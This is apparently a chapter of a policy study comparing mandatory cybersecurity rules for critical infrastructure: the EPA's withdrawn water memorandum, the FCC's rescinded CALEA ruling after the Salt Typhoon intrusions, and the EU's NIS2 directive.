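The Biden administration wanted to regulate cybersecurity in other sectors as it had in pipelines. Its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2, 2023, said that voluntary cooperation had brought real improvements but that, without mandatory requirements, results had been inadequate and inconsistent. Congress had rejected a general law in 2012, so the strategy told agencies to use their existing powers and to ask Congress for more only where the law left gaps. It favored rules that specified outcomes and were based on existing standards such as the NIST framework. It also urged regulators to consider how companies would pay for compliance.

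EPA issued its water memorandum the next day. States already inspect water systems' wells, pumps, pipes and operations about every three years, in what are called sanitary surveys. Existing regulations required inspectors to evaluate equipment and operation, and EPA now interpreted this requirement to include the cybersecurity of the computers that run the equipment. If an inspector found a significant weakness, the utility would have to fix it. Such an inspection would have been the first time anyone with authority over the six-person utility asked about its shared password.

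In April, Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa asked a federal appeals court to overturn the memorandum. They argued that EPA had presented a new rule as an interpretation and skipped the public notice the law requires for rules, according to JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles. Two trade groups, the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, joined the challenge. The court put the memorandum on hold on July 12. EPA withdrew it on October 11, and Fox (2023) gave the litigation as the reason in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*. The court therefore never decided whether EPA's reading of the regulations was right.

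The utilities' practical objections were at least as strong as the legal one. NACWA, an association of wastewater utilities, says in *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023) that the national water groups told EPA in January, before the memorandum came out, that the surveys would be ineffective and burdensome. Sanitary inspectors know about wells and chlorine, but few could judge the security of a remote connection. MeriTalk reported that opponents also said utilities would pass the cost on to customers. EPA offered training and technical help but could not give every state a staff of security inspectors.

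Six weeks after the withdrawal, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff switched to manual control. The controller was an Israeli-made device of a type that often still had its factory password. A security inspection could have caught such a flaw, but surveys were three years apart, so Aliquippa would probably not have been inspected under the memorandum before the attack.

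No comparable inspection requirement has replaced the memorandum. A 2018 law still requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computers, and to certify to EPA every five years that they have done so, but they do not have to meet a security standard. EPA said in 2024 that more than 70 percent of the systems it had recently inspected were violating basic parts of this law, though it had not chosen those systems at random. The agency still offers assessments and advice. In January 2026 the sector still had no comprehensive rules setting a cybersecurity baseline, according to Morgan Lewis' *Understanding the Cybersecurity Risks Flooding the Water and Wastewater Systems Sector* (2026).

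The parts of the 2023 strategy that rest on clear older statutes have generally lasted better. The pipeline directives remain, and in 2025 the Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule for ships and ports took effect under a 2002 maritime security law. A telecom security rule adopted in January 2025, based on a new reading of a 1994 wiretapping law, lasted only until that November. The strategy's approach also became riskier in court in 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. An agency that finds a cybersecurity duty in an old law now has to convince a court that its reading is the best one.

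### Little evidence about breaches

None of this shows that mandatory rules reduce successful attacks. For *An Improvised Patchwork*, the most useful comparison of sectors, Atkins and Lawson (2021) interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior managers. They found that partnership worked much better in some sectors than in others. The main predictors of success were how directly cyberattacks threatened a company's operations and how much regulatory pressure it faced. Competition within an industry also mattered, as did the lead agency's expertise, money and existing relationships with companies.

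Atkins and Lawson found that companies cooperated more successfully where regulators put pressure on them, which contradicts the idea that regulation and partnership are opposites. But interviews about how well a policy works can't establish how many intrusions it prevented. Companies under regulatory pressure also tend to have other advantages. Big power companies have had engineers, money and a tradition of mutual aid for decades, and they might defend themselves better than water utilities even if nobody required them to.

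Audits help only a little in judging whether cybersecurity rules work. In 2024 EPA's inspector general scanned 1,062 water systems from the outside and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97, which served about 27 million people. Without the same scan of power companies, researchers can't use this result to judge the effect of the power companies' rules. The best available test might be to compare intrusions at power plants just above and just below the 1,500-megawatt threshold, since those plants would be similar in most ways except the standards they must meet. This would require detailed incident records, which companies and NERC have security reasons to keep private.

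Compliance does not guarantee safety. Mark Bristow, an infrastructure security specialist quoted in MITRE's *ICS regulations improve cybersecurity environments limitations prevail*, calls the requirements a great step but says that alone they can't stop even rudimentary intrusions. Research from George Mason University, described in Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety*, finds that a company can meet major federal standards and still run equipment too poorly engineered to withstand an attack. LSE's *Private companies operating critical infrastructure are not taking cybersecurity threats seriously enough* (2024) reports that electric companies mentioned ransomware only four times in a set of annual risk filings. This suggests that years of mandatory standards had not made ransomware a leading business concern, although the filings are a poor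 measure of security work because lawyers write them for investors.

### Why two mandates lasted and one did not

It is easier to explain why a mandate survived than to measure what it achieved.

| | Electricity standards | Pipeline directives | Water memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A 2005 law on mandatory grid standards | A 2001 law with emergency powers | A new reading of older inspection rules |
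| Who writes the duties | Industry teams, with FERC's approval | TSA sets outcomes and companies propose plans | EPA |
| Who checks | NERC's regional auditors | TSA | State sanitary inspectors |
| Who pays | Customers, with cost recovery guaranteed for transmission | Pipeline companies and their customers | Local ratepayers |
| Result | In force since 2008 | Renewed since 2021 | Withdrawn after seven months |

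Clear statutory authority seems necessary but not sufficient, as the pipeline case shows. TSA had the same authority for almost twenty years before the Colonial Pipeline attack but did not use it to require cybersecurity measures. The attack made mandatory rules politically possible, as the 2003 blackout had for electricity. Water utilities have had worrying incidents, but no cyberattack has cut off water to millions of people, which may partly explain why the memorandum had so few defenders.

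Whether companies will accept a mandate seems to depend on whether industry helped write it. TSA's July 2021 pipeline directive was legally sound but had to be rewritten within a year, after which complaints subsided. The electricity standards have the broadest industry support and the slowest revisions, and both probably result from letting companies vote on them.

Regulators need technical staff to judge the evidence, and even the power industry complains about auditors who understand office computers but not power plants. *Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2023), a report from CSC 2.0, the successor to a congressional cybersecurity commission, urged the government to give the sectors' lead agencies enough resources to do their jobs. The case for guaranteed cost recovery is weaker, since the pipeline directives have lasted without a special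 guarantee. But those directives apply to only about a hundred critical operators, most of them large, and their position differs from that of a town that has to raise water bills to pay for a firewall.

The water industry has itself proposed copying the electricity model. AWWA, the water works association, had fought EPA's memorandum, but a week after EPA withdrew it, the association repeated its call for strong cybersecurity measures (AWWA 2023). It wants an industry-led body to write standards that EPA would approve and enforce. A bill to create such a body was introduced in the House in 2024 and again in 2025. The main difficulty is the number of water systems. NERC's security standards apply to 1,673 organizations, whereas the country has more than 150,000 public water systems, including those at places like schools and campgrounds. The bill would cover only the roughly 10,000 systems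 that serve at least 3,300 people, and a utility with six employees could be covered or exempt.

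## Salt Typhoon and the telecom security rule that was withdrawn

After Chinese state-backed hackers broke into some of the country's largest carriers, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and internet companies, ruled in January 2025 that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks. It rescinded the ruling that November, calling it unlawful and saying that cooperation with the carriers worked better. Unlike EPA with its water memorandum, the FCC was not facing a court order.

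### What the hackers reached

Salt Typhoon is security companies' name for the hackers whose intrusions into telecom companies became public in September 2024. By December, the White House had counted at least nine American telecom companies among the victims, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. T-Mobile said it had detected attempts and stopped them. By August 2025, officials had counted at least 200 affected American organizations, and that month the United States and 12 partner countries warned that the hackers were also targeting transportation and lodging companies, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Salt Typhoon Cyberattacks*. The FBI says more than 80 countries were affected.

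The hackers took call records, which show whom a person spoke to, when, for how long and from where. In some cases they also captured calls and text messages. The Record's *FCC plans vote to remove cyber regulations* reports that they concentrated on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff. The hackers also reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, and the FBI has confirmed that they copied some of the information there. A foreign government could use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its spies the FBI is watching.

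Most of this harm fell on customers and the government, and customers cannot tell how well a carrier maintains its routers. The earlier two-firm model leaves these losses out of L, which counts only the firm's own loss.

The carriers lacked basic defenses. At one company, a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers, so hackers who took it over could reach the whole network. Biden administration officials said the campaign would have been much harder if carriers had kept their software updated, watched for unusual activity and required a second login step for administrators. In December 2024, CISA and the FBI published advice for carriers that was much the same as what the six-person water utility needs. It included keeping activity logs, listing their devices and changing default passwords, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks*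 (2024).

Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, gave a similar account in February 2026, CyberScoop reported. He said Salt Typhoon had not generally relied on previously unknown software flaws, and he urged companies to secure the inside of their networks as well as the perimeter.

### Finding a security duty in a wiretap law

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994 because changing technology was making wiretaps harder. The act requires carriers to build their networks so that police with legal authority can listen in. Section 105, quoted in GAO's *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), guards against abuse of that access. It requires a carrier to ensure that any interception or access to call-identifying information "effected within its switching premises," where its equipment routes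 calls, can be activated only with lawful authorization and the involvement of one of its own employees.

*Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), adopted on January 15, set out the FCC's broader reading of the law. The FCC reasoned that if only authorized interceptions may take place, a carrier must prevent all others, whether by a rogue police officer or a foreign spy. Hackers often get in through an office computer or a supplier and then move toward the sensitive equipment. In the FCC's view, protecting only the switches therefore can't prevent their misuse, so the duty must cover how the carrier runs its entire network. The FCC concluded that a carrier was unlikely to be obeying the law if it kept default passwords or didn't require a second login step. Leaving known flaws unfixed would also appear to fall short.

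The 2025 ruling had a partial precedent in 2019, when the FCC read section 105 as requiring carriers to avoid the risk that suppliers of untrusted equipment would secretly activate surveillance. The 2025 ruling extended this duty to how carriers manage their equipment as well as what they buy.

The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed a more detailed rule, which would have required carriers, broadcasters, satellite operators and others to write and carry out security plans and certify every year that they had done so. The certification requirement resembled the one in the Senate's original 2012 bill. The proposal could not take effect until the public had commented and the FCC had voted again. Two commissioners dissented, including Brendan Carr, who became chairman when Trump returned to office five days later.

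### Why the FCC changed its mind

Three trade associations, CTIA, NCTA and USTelecom, asked the FCC in February 2025 to rescind the ruling. On November 20, the FCC voted 2 to 1 to rescind it and also withdrew the proposed rule. *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the rescission order, which has the same title as the ruling, argues that the earlier commission misread the law.

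According to the order, section 105 covers only a carrier's switching premises, but the ruling applied it to the entire company. The order also argues that "interception" means capturing a communication in transit, which is how courts have read the federal wiretap law. Measures such as stronger passwords go further because they also protect stored data. The order adds that the FCC can enforce its own rules under CALEA but only courts can enforce the statute directly, so the FCC could not create an enforceable duty just by announcing what the statute meant.

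The argument about switching premises is the strongest. Section 105's references to "activating" an interception and to a carrier's employee suggest that Congress had in mind someone turning on a wiretap. The January ruling was right that an insecure office network endangers the switches, but a law does not cover the office network merely because covering it would make the law more effective. After the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on agencies' interpretations, the FCC could not count on judges to defer to its broader reading. If the narrower reading is correct, section 105 may not even cover the theft of stored call records.

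However, the legal argument does not justify everything the FCC did. Even on the narrow reading, section 105 covers the misuse of wiretap systems, and a related law requires the FCC to write rules that make carriers prevent unauthorized interceptions. The FCC says in the order that the proper way to implement CALEA is a rule adopted after public comment. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, had proposed a bipartisan effort to write one, but she says in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that the majority declined. She also argues that section 105 does impose a cybersecurity duty, and she suspects the majority of calling policies unlawful because it dislikes them. Her example is the FCC's data breach notification rules, which had recently survived a legal challenge.

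The FCC's complaint in the order about the lack of public comment is a fair criticism of the ruling but a poor reason to withdraw the proposed rule, which was itself a request for comments. The FCC never published the proposal in the Federal Register, so the comment period never opened. It then noted in the order that there was no public record to consider.

The order also calls the ruling too vague because it did not tell carriers which weaknesses to fix first, and too rigid because it treated all carriers alike. A small rural phone company might reasonably have made both complaints. But the ruling did name several practices, including changing default passwords, and the order acknowledges that the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses."

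### Would a mandate have slowed the response?

Carr's main practical argument is that a mandate would damage cooperation. He says in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that no intelligence official had encouraged a vote for the January ruling, and that Biden-era cyber officials had warned it would be counterproductive. He does not name the cyber officials, and others in the Biden administration publicly promoted the ruling as a key response to the attacks. The trade associations argue in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) that companies need agility to deal with complex threats.

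Some independent evidence supports this view. Machtinger said the companies that worked with the FBI and CISA early had been the most successful at limiting the damage. That may partly be because companies with good security teams are quicker to call for help. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025), a former CISA official, recalls spending weeks reassuring Salt Typhoon victims who worried that CISA would pass what they told it to a separate government investigation. If an advisory board with no power to punish companies made them hesitate, a regulator that could fine them might well have done the same.

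Gomez supports cooperation but calls the new approach "handshake agreements without teeth." She points out that the FCC's order lists cybersecurity requirements that carriers already face under securities and state law. She argues this shows that the FCC accepts the need for some requirements, and that the existing ones did not address the weaknesses Salt Typhoon used. In August 2025, Carr's FCC had itself required undersea cable operators to write and carry out security risk plans. The FCC says it had clearer legal authority there, which is a reason to look for similar authority over phone companies or ask Congress for it.

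Congress could also reduce companies' fear of disclosure by combining a telecom security standard with protections like those CIRCIA gives to incident reports. A deadline for replacing default passwords would not stop an engineer from calling the FBI, though a company that had missed the deadline might let its lawyers decide whether to call.

### What the carriers promised

The FCC says that providers agreed to "extensive, urgent, and coordinated efforts" to protect their networks. Footnotes in the draft order attribute this phrase, and the list of improvements that follows it, to a letter that lawyers for the trade associations filed on October 16, 2025. The FCC's order says that "some" carriers have taken these steps, "where practical and commensurate with the risk." The table shows what an outsider would need to know to check a few of them.

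| What the carriers say they are doing | What would show whether it worked |
|---|---|
| Fixing known flaws faster | The average time to install an update, before and after |
| Updating access controls | How many routers one account can reach |
| Searching harder for intruders | How much of the network each search covered, and what it found |
| Closing unnecessary outbound connections | How many remain open |

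The order gives none of these figures. A carrier that cut its time to fix a serious flaw from 180 days to 150 would have accelerated its updates, but an attacker would still have five months to use the flaw. The order's account of the letter also doesn't mention default passwords or a second login step, although carriers may count both under access controls.

The promises about information sharing are more specific. Leading carriers set up the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, and the security chiefs of American and Canadian providers have their own forum. But members can exchange warnings without fixing their own routers, as with the older sharing centers.

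The FCC did not answer when The Record asked which companies had made commitments and what they had promised. It may know more than it has published, and there are good reasons not to publish details of a carrier's weaknesses. But it could have said how many carriers had agreed to each step and whether anyone was checking. Gomez's objection that there is no standard for measuring compliance therefore seems right. The commitments may be sincere, and some carriers have probably improved a great deal, but the only evidence the public has is the industry's own statements.

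### Are the hackers gone?

In December 2024, federal officials said they did not yet know the full extent of the intrusions and that the hackers still had access to telecom networks. Some carriers have since said they removed the hackers. In June 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, asked AT&T and Verizon for documents to prove it, and in November she said neither had supplied them. She then asked Carr for any evidence the FCC had received, including reports by outside investigators, and urged him to keep the ruling.

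In its order, the FCC said that some of the vulnerabilities Salt Typhoon targeted "are still being exploited," but it did not say where. Three months later, Machtinger described the threat as still very much ongoing. Neither statement shows that the hackers remain inside a particular carrier, since they could have lost access to one network and be attacking another. But there is no public evidence that they have left every network they entered.

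A congressional investigation in August 2026 found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States, despite federal efforts to push them out (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One of their networks appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. Internet traffic crosses many companies' networks, so this does not prove that the company helped the hackers. The carriers' continued presence suggests that someone needs to check whether restrictions work, even when they are mandatory.

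### The investigation that stopped

The best hope of an independent account was the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts that President Biden created by executive order in 2021, loosely modeled on the board that investigates plane crashes. In its most important report, in March 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from stealing American officials' emails, and criticized the company's security culture. Microsoft's chief executive then told employees to put security ahead of other priorities. The board had no regulatory power, so this was a success for cooperation and publicity.

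The Cyber Safety Review Board was still reviewing Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025, along with the members of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The department said it wanted to end the misuse of resources and focus on national security, according to Security Magazine's *Trump administration dismisses Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* (2025). SC Media's *Trump's disbanding of Cyber Safety Review Board draws ire* reports that the department invited the members to reapply. By September the administration had appointed no replacements, though it had kept the executive order that created the board.

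Greene, who helped design the board and later served on it, thinks it should return with changes. He wants it to have a limited power to demand information, because a company less willing than Microsoft could block a review by refusing to take part. He also wants it to be clearly separate from CISA, so that victims can ask CISA for help without worrying about the board. Finally, he argues that it should review an attack only after the attack is over. By that standard the Salt Typhoon review probably began too early, which is a reason to postpone it but not to abandon it.

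### A disputed repeal and a voluntary bill

At Cantwell's request, GAO examined whether the FCC should have sent its November order to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules before they take effect, so that Congress can reject them. The FCC argued that its order was an adjudication, which agencies use to settle particular cases, rather than a rule. On July 29, 2026, GAO disagreed because the order applied to every carrier and set policy for the future.

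GAO's decision undercuts the FCC's claim to have followed better procedures than its predecessor. But GAO's reasoning would probably apply to the January ruling too, since that also affected every carrier. GAO did not consider that question. Its decision did not restore the January ruling, and GAO can't force the FCC to comply. If Congress voted to reject the order, Trump could veto the resolution. No court has decided which commission read section 105 correctly.

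A different lawsuit led to the release of a report that CISA had commissioned and then kept secret for four years. The June 2022 report warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). It became public on November 19, 2026, after a suit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that had also opposed the carriers' petition to the FCC.

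Senator Ron Wyden says that if CISA had published the report in 2022, Congress could have passed mandatory standards in time to prevent the hacks. That seems optimistic. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses the report described, an old system that phone networks use to exchange signals, for early reconnaissance but not to break in. Congress had also rejected mandatory standards before, despite plenty of warnings. The secrecy still did harm, because publishing the report was one of the few ways CISA could have pressured carriers.

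Several Republican senators, including Mike Rounds, had supported calls for telecom security standards after the attacks. The main bill since then, the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act, relies on voluntary practices. Mark Warner and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, introduced it on September 24, 2026. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, reports that it would give a group of officials, carriers and experts 18 months to write best practices, which the group would review every two years or after a major incident. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, the first practices might not appear until July 2028, nearly four years after the intrusions became public.

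Cruz argues that rigid federal mandates quickly become outdated. This is a serious objection to detailed technical rules, as the power industry's experience with password standards shows. It is a weaker one to requiring the defenses missing here, because security specialists have recommended most of them for years. The bill's best feature is optional certification by independent assessors, which the revised 2012 bill also included. But a carrier that still lets one account control 100,000 routers could choose not to apply.

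## The EU's NIS2 Directive and mandatory security duties

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, requires companies and public bodies in 18 sectors, including phone companies, to take security measures, report serious incidents and accept inspection. It covers far more of the economy than the Senate's original 2012 bill would have, and companies that break the rules can be fined millions of euros. But a directive binds only governments, so each of the 27 member states has to write the duties into its own law. In July 2026, more than 20 months after the deadline, four still had not finished.

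### Why the 2016 directive was too loose

NIS2 replaced a 2016 directive that let each member state decide which companies counted as operators of essential services. In 2019 the European Commission, the EU's executive, reported that one state had named 20 operators and another 10,897. When it proposed NIS2 a year later, it noted that some states had left out major hospitals, while another covered almost every healthcare provider.

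States also had wide discretion over which security measures to require, which incidents companies had to report and how officials would check compliance. According to the preamble to NIS2, which draws on the Commission's review, the old directive got every state to write a security strategy and build up its capabilities. The preamble also describes the harm from uneven national rules. A company working in several countries faced different and sometimes conflicting requirements, and weak rules in one country could expose its neighbors to attack.

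The second problem resembles the earlier two-firm model, with countries in place of firms. A government that requires little security of its companies saves them money, while other countries bear part of the risk. Better information would not change this incentive, which is a good argument for a common minimum standard.

### Who has to comply

NIS2 mostly replaces member states' discretion over which organizations to cover with a size test. It covers medium-sized and larger organizations in the listed sectors, which broadly means those with at least 50 employees, or with annual turnover and total assets both above €10 million. Eleven of the sectors are "of high criticality," including energy, transport, banking, health, water and digital infrastructure. The other seven include food, chemicals, waste, postal services and some manufacturing.

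Providers of public phone and internet networks and central governments have to comply with NIS2 whatever their size. A water utility with six employees would normally be exempt, though the national government could require it to comply if a failure would seriously threaten public health.

NIS2, unlike the 2012 bill, applies to all the systems a company uses in its operations, including those in the billing office. It also covers cloud providers and managed service providers, which run other organizations' computer systems. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers products. Since September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026).

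NIS2 divides organizations into essential and important entities. Both have the same basic duties, but authorities supervise them differently.

| | Essential entities | Important entities |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | A large power company; a medium-sized phone network | A medium-sized power company; a large food producer |
| Supervision | Random checks and regular audits, even if nothing has gone wrong | Inspections and audits once there is evidence of a violation |
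| Maximum fine | At least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | At least €7 million or 1.4 percent, whichever is higher |
| Last resort | Suspending a license, or temporarily barring the chief executive from managing the company | States need not provide either |

The words "at least" mean that a state can set a higher maximum but not a lower one. In both categories, the percentage exceeds the fixed amount once turnover passes €500 million.

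### What Articles 20 and 21 require

Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures. They must cover at least ten areas:

- risk analysis and security policies
- handling incidents
- backups, recovery and crisis management
- the security of suppliers
- safe purchasing and maintenance, including fixing known flaws
- checks on whether the measures work
- basic security habits and training
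- encryption
- staff security, access to systems and an inventory of equipment
- a second login step and secure communications, where appropriate

NIS2's list of required security measures has a lot in common with the NIST framework, but under NIS2 an authority can decide that a company's security target was too low. When a company judges which measures are proportionate, it must consider its size, the cost of the measures and the harm an incident could do to society, so it has to count losses that fall on others.

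Article 20 requires board members to approve the company's security measures, oversee them and take training. National law must make it possible to hold them liable if the company fails to comply. But states do not have to make board members compensate outsiders harmed by a violation, so NIS2 imposes much less than the full liability that Kunreuther and Heal considered.

### An intrusion at a medium-sized power company

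Suppose a company distributes electricity in a member state that has put NIS2 into national law. It has 120 employees, a turnover of €40 million and no parent company. It is an "important" entity under the directive, unless the state has designated it as "essential". An intruder gets in with a password stolen from a maintenance contractor.

| Time | At the company | Under Article 23 |
|---|---|---|
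| Tuesday, 2 a.m. | The intruder logs in unnoticed | No deadline yet |
| Tuesday, 6 a.m. | An engineer sees an odd login and starts checking | Still no deadline, because nobody knows how serious it is |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Staff confirm that the intruder could switch off three substations | The company is aware of a significant incident, so the deadlines start running |
| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | Staff have cut the remote link and are running the substations by hand | Early warning due, saying whether the company suspects a crime and whether other countries could be affected |
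| Thursday, 8 a.m. | Investigators are tracing the intruder's movements | The national response team should have replied by now if it could, with advice if the company asked for it |
| Friday, 8 a.m. | The company knows which systems the intruder reached | Fuller notification due, with a first assessment of the damage and any available indicators |
| One month after the notification | The repairs are done | Final report due, covering the likely cause, the damage and the remedies |

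An electricity company must report an intrusion even if the power stays on, because an incident counts as significant if it could cause severe disruption. If the company expects power cuts, it should also warn its customers. If the intruder copied customers' personal data, the company may have to send a separate report to the data protection authority, generally within 72 hours. If the intruder is still in the company's systems when the final report is due, the company files a progress report instead and submits the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

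Reporting alone must not increase the company's liability. This protection is narrower than the one in the American reporting law, because the directive does not stop an authority from acting on what it reads. If the final report mentions that the contractor's account had no second login step, the authority has evidence of a possible violation and can inspect the company, order an independent audit (normally at the company's expense), and set a deadline for fixing the problem.

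The authority can also fine the company. Since 1.4 percent of the company's turnover is €560,000, the €7 million maximum applies, more than a sixth of its annual turnover. A fine that large seems unlikely for a first violation, because the authority must consider how serious the failure was, whether the company was negligent and how well it cooperated.

Waiting for evidence before inspecting saves inspectors' time but weakens the deterrent. In the two-firm model, with protection costing 22 and an unprotected neighbor, a fine of just over 8 was enough to make a firm protect itself if it was certain to pay the fine otherwise. If inspectors come only after a breach, an unprotected firm faces the fine 44 percent of the time, so the fine has to exceed about 18. This assumes the firm reports every breach, but a firm that expects an inspection to follow has a reason not to report. NIS2 tries to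 counter this by treating a failure to report as a serious violation in itself.

### Late laws and few fines

Member states had until October 17, 2024 to pass laws implementing NIS2, and most missed the deadline. That November, the European Commission sent formal notices to 23 of the 27. According to the compliance website ComplianceHub, the Commission sent final warnings to 19 states in May 2025, and roughly 20 states had finished passing their laws by January 2026.

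On July 8, 2026, the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice (Law Society of Ireland, *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill*, 2026). It asked the court to impose a lump sum on each country, plus daily penalties until it complied (The Record, *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*). Ireland's law was still a draft bill. By late August, the country faced a penalty of €2.8 million plus daily fines (The Irish Times, *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines*, 2026).

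A government can't enforce a directive against a company until it has passed a national law implementing it, so companies in the four countries still had whatever duties older national laws gave them. Companies in Belgium, which met the deadline, had been under the new rules since October 2024.

There is little public evidence of fines even where the laws are in force. Grosereanu (2026) reported in *Se scriu deja primele amenzi* that Romania's cybersecurity authority had begun procedures for its first fines by September 2026. Romanian fines start at 1,000 lei, about €200, and can reach €10 million or a percentage of turnover. Figures for supposed NIS2 fines elsewhere have circulated, but Legiscope, a company that tracks enforcement, left them out of its 2026 edition because it couldn't link them to adequate official evidence.

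Without fines, nobody yet knows how strict the supervisors will be. This does not prove that the law is failing, because states had until April 2025 just to list the organizations they had to supervise, and a sensible authority would probably start with warnings.

### More money, slow repairs

The best data on how companies have responded comes from yearly surveys by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The latest, *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), is based on answers from 1,080 professionals in the high-criticality sectors. Seventy percent named compliance with rules such as NIS2 as a main reason for their security spending in 2024. Asked what the money had achieved, 45 percent mentioned better compliance, 41 percent better risk management and 35 percent faster incident detection. Only 4 percent had seen no measurable improvement.

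Security spending rose sharply, mostly before the deadline. According to ComplexDiscovery, the median security budget doubled from €0.7 million in 2022 to €1.4 million in 2023, then rose slightly to €1.5 million in 2024. Companies may have been preparing early for NIS2, which the EU adopted in December 2022, but they had other reasons to spend more, including ransomware and the war in Ukraine.

ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* reports that 89 percent of organizations surveyed in 2024 expected to need more security staff to comply. But a year later, security staff made up 10.6 percent of IT staff, the lowest share ENISA had recorded, mainly because the rest of the IT workforce had grown faster.

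In the survey, 28 percent of organizations took more than three months to install critical updates on critical systems, and 30 percent had not tested or assessed their security in the past year.

| | More than three months to install critical updates | No security assessment in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| All organizations | 28% | 30% |
| Small and medium-sized organizations | 51% | 63% |
| IT service providers | 45% | 43% |

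The last row is the most worrying because IT service providers have access to many customers' systems, so a provider's slow repairs expose all of them, including the careful ones. There is also little sign of progress. In ENISA's 2022 survey, 56 percent of organizations took more than a month to install updates, and in the 2025 survey roughly 60 percent did. The comparison is rough, partly because the later survey included newly regulated sectors.

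ENISA's conclusion is more optimistic than its data supports. Half of the respondents called fixing security flaws one of the hardest NIS2 requirements, and the agency takes this as a sign that the law is "raising the bar." But the questionnaire offered only NIS2 requirements as answers, and companies found installing updates difficult long before the law existed. The respondents were also describing their own employers, and 83 percent worked for large enterprises, although medium-sized ones probably have more left to do.

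The average country scored 71.53 out of 100 on ENISA's 2026 cybersecurity index, but Zorz points out that the index measures national policy and practice, so it is a poor guide to how fast a particular supplier fixes its systems. ENISA also changed its method that year, so the score can't be compared with the 2024 score. A separate ENISA assessment found steady improvement across the critical sectors in 2026, with banking, electricity and telecommunications among the most mature, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA identifies risk zone sectors in EU cybersecurity assessment*. Health, water, rail and space remained in a "risk zone" because their defenses were weak relative to their importance. Paganini (2026), in *ENISA NIS360 2026*, reports that maturity within the space sector varies with whether a company falls under NIS2. That could be because the law works or because larger companies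 have better security anyway.

None of these figures shows whether NIS2 has prevented attacks. ENISA recorded 8,257 incidents in 2025 (Muncaster, 2026, *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident*), but 51 percent were low-impact attempts to overwhelm websites with traffic. ENISA could identify how the attackers got in for only 5 percent of intrusions. A reporting duty can also raise the count while security improves, because victims who used to keep quiet now report incidents.

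Some countries' delays in passing laws to implement NIS2 could allow a better test of its effects. Researchers could compare similar companies in Belgium and the Netherlands before and after October 2024, or companies just above and below 50 employees in the same country. They would need incident records that do not depend on the reporting duty, such as insurance claims.

### Cost, overlap and scarce inspectors

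The objection about cost is strongest for smaller companies. In ENISA's 2024 survey, 34 percent of small and medium-sized organizations said they would not be able to ask for the extra money they needed to comply. NIS2's size test, its lighter supervision of important entities and its rule that measures must be proportionate all help, but a company of 60 people may still struggle to work out what "proportionate" means and may pay a consultant to explain it. American power companies had the same trouble with standards that specified only outcomes.

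The reporting paperwork is easier to defend, because the early warning can be short and the response team should reply to the company within a day where possible. Overlapping laws are a bigger burden. One intrusion can require reports under both NIS2 and data protection law, and in several countries if the company works across borders. In ENISA's 2025 survey, 23 percent of organizations named differences between countries' rules as their main obstacle to complying.

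NIS2 reduces some of the overlap. Where a sector has its own EU law with equivalent duties, as finance does, that law applies instead. If a data protection authority has already fined a company, regulators can't fine it again under NIS2 for the same conduct. But NIS2 lets member states set stricter requirements than its own, so it can't fully remove the differences between national rules that it was meant to fix.

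The Commission has accepted part of the criticism. In November 2025 it proposed a single online entry point where companies could file the incident reports that several EU laws require. This would save effort during an emergency without weakening anyone's defenses. On January 20, 2026 it proposed amendments to NIS2 to clarify the law and make compliance easier, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*. The amendments include a new category for companies slightly above medium size, to lower their costs. However, states that had only just passed their NIS2 laws would have to change them again.

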